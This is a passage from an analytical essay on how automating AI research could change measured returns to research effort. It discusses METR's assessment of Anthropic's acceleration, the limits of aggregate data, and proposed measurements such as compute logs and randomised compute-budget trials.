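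There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback and easily checked results. Their measure also concerns trials run one after another, so doubling it means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time with half as many chips. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months. Even a perfect researcher has to run the experiment that produces the final result, which limits the saving on any one problem.

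The tasks covered data, pre-training and post-training, so AI's skill at choosing experiments seems to help several compute-heavy activities. At small scale, this skill therefore offsets the tilt. Whether it also does so at the scale of leading models again depends on how well small trials predict large ones.

Some advances need few or no experiments. An engineer can sometimes prove that a rearranged calculation gives the same answer in fewer steps, and then needs only a short test to confirm the speed-up. Chan and colleagues list such progress among the possible ways around a shortage of compute, along with a general shift towards approaches that rely on compute less. It helps work on kernels most, and also work on scaffolding. Unlike experiments that use less compute or are better chosen, it strengthens the existing tilt towards research that needs little compute, because the laboratory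 keeps making progress by doing more of that research.

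## Has the mix already shifted, and can the data show an effect on returns?

The research mix has already changed several times, which is the strongest reason to doubt that automation will make the historical exponent obsolete. In the mid-2010s, researchers were replacing one type of network with another. After the Transformer appeared in 2017, leading laboratories kept its basic design and put more effort into training larger models on more and better data. From about 2024, they shifted effort towards post-training, especially the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

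An exponent estimated over such a period averages over the changes. For example, Erdil and colleagues fitted a single exponent to the whole Stockfish series, which includes the switch to neural-network methods in 2020. If a single exponent could describe chess research before and after that switch, one might also describe AI research before and after automation.

But the published exponents cover fewer of these shifts than the objection assumes. They include the move from new architectures to larger models but provide little evidence about the move to reinforcement learning. The computer vision estimate ends in 2022, the best-known efficiency study of language models ends in 2023, and neither output measure captures post-training.

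That later move may have sped up progress without changing the long-run returns. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending.

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory's total compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, and once it reaches 100%, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. An exponent measured during those two years would therefore include a one-time gain from the rising share.

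One of the statistical models Epoch AI uses to test whether AI capabilities have accelerated fits separate trends to reasoning models and to all others. The arrival of reasoning models can therefore appear as a single jump, a lasting change in slope, or both. Because the test uses data only on capabilities, it can't show how much research produced the change.

### How automation differs from earlier shifts

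People chose the earlier shifts in the research mix, when an hour of a researcher's time cost about the same whether it went into kernels or architectures. A laboratory that keeps moving staff to the most productive work stays close to the best split, where small changes in the mix hardly affect the measured exponent. Automation, by contrast, makes labour much cheaper in some activities than in others, so the best split changes and research input can grow at very different rates across activities.

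This reply is not fully convincing, because relative costs changed in the past too. Computing power became cheaper relative to wages, which favoured compute-heavy research. AI labour has the opposite effect, making labour cheaper relative to compute. Forecasters are therefore applying the historical exponent to a period in which relative costs move in the opposite direction.

AI already affects what researchers try by making ideas quicker to implement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an Anthropic researcher who says staff used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI assistance. This is the change in behaviour that the reply predicts, although one person's account cannot show which activities gained most.

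### What Anthropic's spending shows

Anthropic has published more about its research spending than most AI companies, but not enough to show a shift between activities. Its total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

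Anthropic has also estimated how it divided its research compute during one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives two of the shares, about 6% for safety work and about 12% for AI-driven research and development.

The 12% is lower than the 26% of research work that Claude led in August. One would expect a gap in this direction if AI first took over research that needs little compute. But Anthropic weighted the 26% by staff time and the 12% by computing power, and the two categories may not cover the same work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

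A single week of data also can't show a trend. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding by AI has risen 100-fold, but coding serves all five activities, so the rise doesn't show which of them grew. Neither company has published figures over time that separate spending on kernels, data, architecture, post-training and scaffolding. It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that the mix has already shifted towards fast-feedback research.

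### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The pace of progress might show the shift even if spending cannot. METR had unusual access to evidence on this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October 2026, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

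The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

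From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

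Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% leaves out the compute used for experiments. The argument uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour of Anthropic's staff, the company has good reason to double research compute too, to test the extra ideas. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

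The result assumes that additional compute costs no more per chip-hour than the compute Anthropic already has. If the cost of the next chip-hour doubled with every doubling of research compute, Anthropic would add less compute, and the same formula would attribute about 62% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli also infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it worth buying, AI indirectly caused the compute's part of the acceleration too. An estimate of r still has to separate that part from AI's direct contribution, because research compute is an input that the analyst has to count.

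The attribution also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

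Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and the public version has no figures for separate stages of model training.

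The withheld estimates of algorithmic progress are close to the output series needed to calculate r, and METR also saw data on headcount and compute. An evaluator with this access could probably make a better estimate of the aggregate exponent than any published one.

### Why faster progress does not reveal the exponent

In steady growth, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research input. METR's figure measures only the pace of progress. Suppose software efficiency now grows 1.9 times as fast as before.

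- If research input also grows 1.9 times as fast, r has not changed.
- If research input grows at its old rate, r has risen by a factor of 1.9.
- If research input grows four times as fast, r has fallen by about half.

Growth may not be steady either. With λ at 0.6, a one-time rise in research input to 2.9 times its expected level makes progress 1.9 times as fast before the boost fades, even though r stays the same. In the earlier example of automated fast research, growth took about 18 months to move halfway to its new rate, but METR's data cover only the first year after the change.

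METR's output measure may also be biased towards the research that AI speeds up most. The benchmarks are mainly well-specified tasks with answers a computer can grade. If laboratories now do more research whose results a computer can score, the gains should show up most clearly on similar tests. The measure could then rise faster than overall software efficiency, and an exponent based on it would be too high.

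METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This counts against a sudden collapse in r at Anthropic, but it is compatible with a moderate fall, because research input could be growing quickly enough to hide one.

Counting research input is harder still once AI does much of the work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is of similar quality, a researcher's total output must have more than doubled under all the standard economic models considered. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them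 about 12 times as fast at their own work.

These figures measure different things, but an analyst might use any of them for AI's contribution to research input. In doublings, they are about 3 for code, at least 1 for Kwa's estimate and 3.6 for the polls. Since r is the doublings of software efficiency divided by the doublings of research input, the choice could change the estimate of r by a factor of two or three.

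### Three explanations for the same numbers

The earlier example of a laboratory with two activities, fast research with an exponent of 0.5 and slow research with an exponent of 1.0, shows how little we can learn from an aggregate series. Before automation, input to each activity grows by 0.85 log points a year, software efficiency grows by 1.275 log points a year, and the measured r is 1.5.

After AI begins to do some of the research, an analyst finds that research input and software efficiency both grow by 1.7 log points a year. Progress is a third faster than before, but the measured r has fallen to 1.0. At least three things could explain this.

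**The mix changed.** AI raised the growth rate of fast research to 1.7, while slow research kept growing at 0.85. Fast research now makes up nearly all of the total, so the total also grows at 1.7. Neither exponent changed.

**Returns diminished more steeply.** AI raised growth in both activities to 1.7, but good ideas became scarcer, and both exponents fell by a third.

**The analyst overcounted AI labour.** The analyst recorded growth of 1.7 in the input to both activities, but useful input grew by only 1.13. The analyst had measured AI's work by the amount of code or text it produced, much of which added little.

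| Growth in log points a year | Changed mix | Steeper diminishing returns | Overcounted AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted input to fast research | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Counted input to slow research | 0.85 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Efficiency gains from fast research | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Efficiency gains from slow research | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Software efficiency overall | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
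| *True sum of the exponents* | *1.5* | *1.0* | *1.5* |

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI later automated both activities with a fixed number of chips, progress would accelerate under an explanation in which the exponents sum to 1.5, but hold steady under one in which they sum to 1.0.

Data on each activity would show whether the mix had changed, because if it had, input to slow research would be growing half as fast as input to fast research. The same data could not distinguish steeper returns from overcounted labour, because those two columns differ only in the true exponents. Telling them apart requires an independent check on how much useful research a given amount of AI labour provides.

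Uneven automation also has an advantage for anyone trying to estimate the exponents. While inputs to all activities grow at the same rate, the data can reveal only the sum of the exponents. Once the inputs grow at different rates, the separate values become recoverable, even from aggregate output. If the mix explanation is right, the two periods give

0.85 × r_fast + 0.85 × r_slow = 1.275

1.70 × r_fast + 0.85 × r_slow = 1.70

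Subtracting the first equation from the second gives an r_fast of 0.5, so r_slow is 1.0. The calculation requires input figures for each activity and assumes that the exponents stayed constant. Separate output figures would test that assumption.

### Measurements that could separate them

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that would supply some of the missing data. They think companies could fairly easily track the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and capital's share of research spending. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more effort, so they suggest outside organisations build time-tracking software. Because much of this information is commercially sensitive, they recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly published as industry-wide totals.

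These metrics are meant instead to show how far automation has gone, whether safety research keeps up and whether people can still oversee the process. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe research as a sequence of stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A record of time spent at each stage would not distinguish an hour of kernel design from an hour of architecture design, so companies would also have to label the activity. Industry totals would then be useful only if they kept those labels, because a single total would again hide the mix of activities.

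Compute logs could show how much experiment compute goes to each research activity. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all its computing, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI development. Each entry would give the chip-hours used and the type of workload, and their sample entries also name the program and the data. A training run on a new mix of web text would therefore look different from a run on new reinforcement learning tasks. To give totals by activity, the database would need one more label in each entry, for the research activity.

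Companies also have a reason to mislabel entries if the log determines how much research they may do. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough for that, but they estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error that size could hide a gradual change in the mix, but not a large one.

Measuring regularly matters as much as measuring in detail. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data and have them monitor key metrics, including compute allocation. Repeating the July measurements with the same definitions would show changes over time.

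Measuring output by activity requires experiments. Ho and Whitfill proposed one for data, and Patel and Han ran a small-scale example, comparing old and new recipes and text. A laboratory could repeat that test every few months, adding old and new kernels, post-training and scaffolding to the comparison. Combined with labelled inputs, the results would give a first estimate of each exponent.

The check on AI labour is getting harder to do. The obvious method is a randomised trial in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Losing them probably makes the measured speed-up too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also could not reliably record how long each task took.

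Experiments that vary compute avoid this difficulty because nobody has to give up AI. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group innovates. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well. Running such a trial separately for kernels, data and architecture would show whether compute limits some activities more than others. Current estimates of substitution between labour and compute cannot show this.

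At $2 per chip-hour, 100 small trials of the size Hugging Face used for SmolLM3 would cost only about $58,000. But Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether a result holds for the largest models requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues' matrix of elasticities records how strongly each stock speeds up the others. It treats software as a single stock, so it would not reveal a change in the mix within software. A complete account would treat the five activities as separate stocks, which would require 25 elasticities, one for each activity's effect on each of the five, including itself. If better software helped all the activities equally, as the sum rule assumes, five elasticities would be enough.

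Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers what effect doubling staff or compute would have, which could provide rough values for all 25 within weeks. Such answers call for caution, because Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up in polls, while METR estimates a speed-up of about twofold for the company's progress. People may judge their own productivity accurately and still have little idea how much it speeds up the next model. Managers' answers would be more useful if researchers first tested them against random-budget trials in kernel work, where results arrive in minutes. A single trial of architecture at full scale can take three months or more, so those elasticities will probably depend on judgement the longest.
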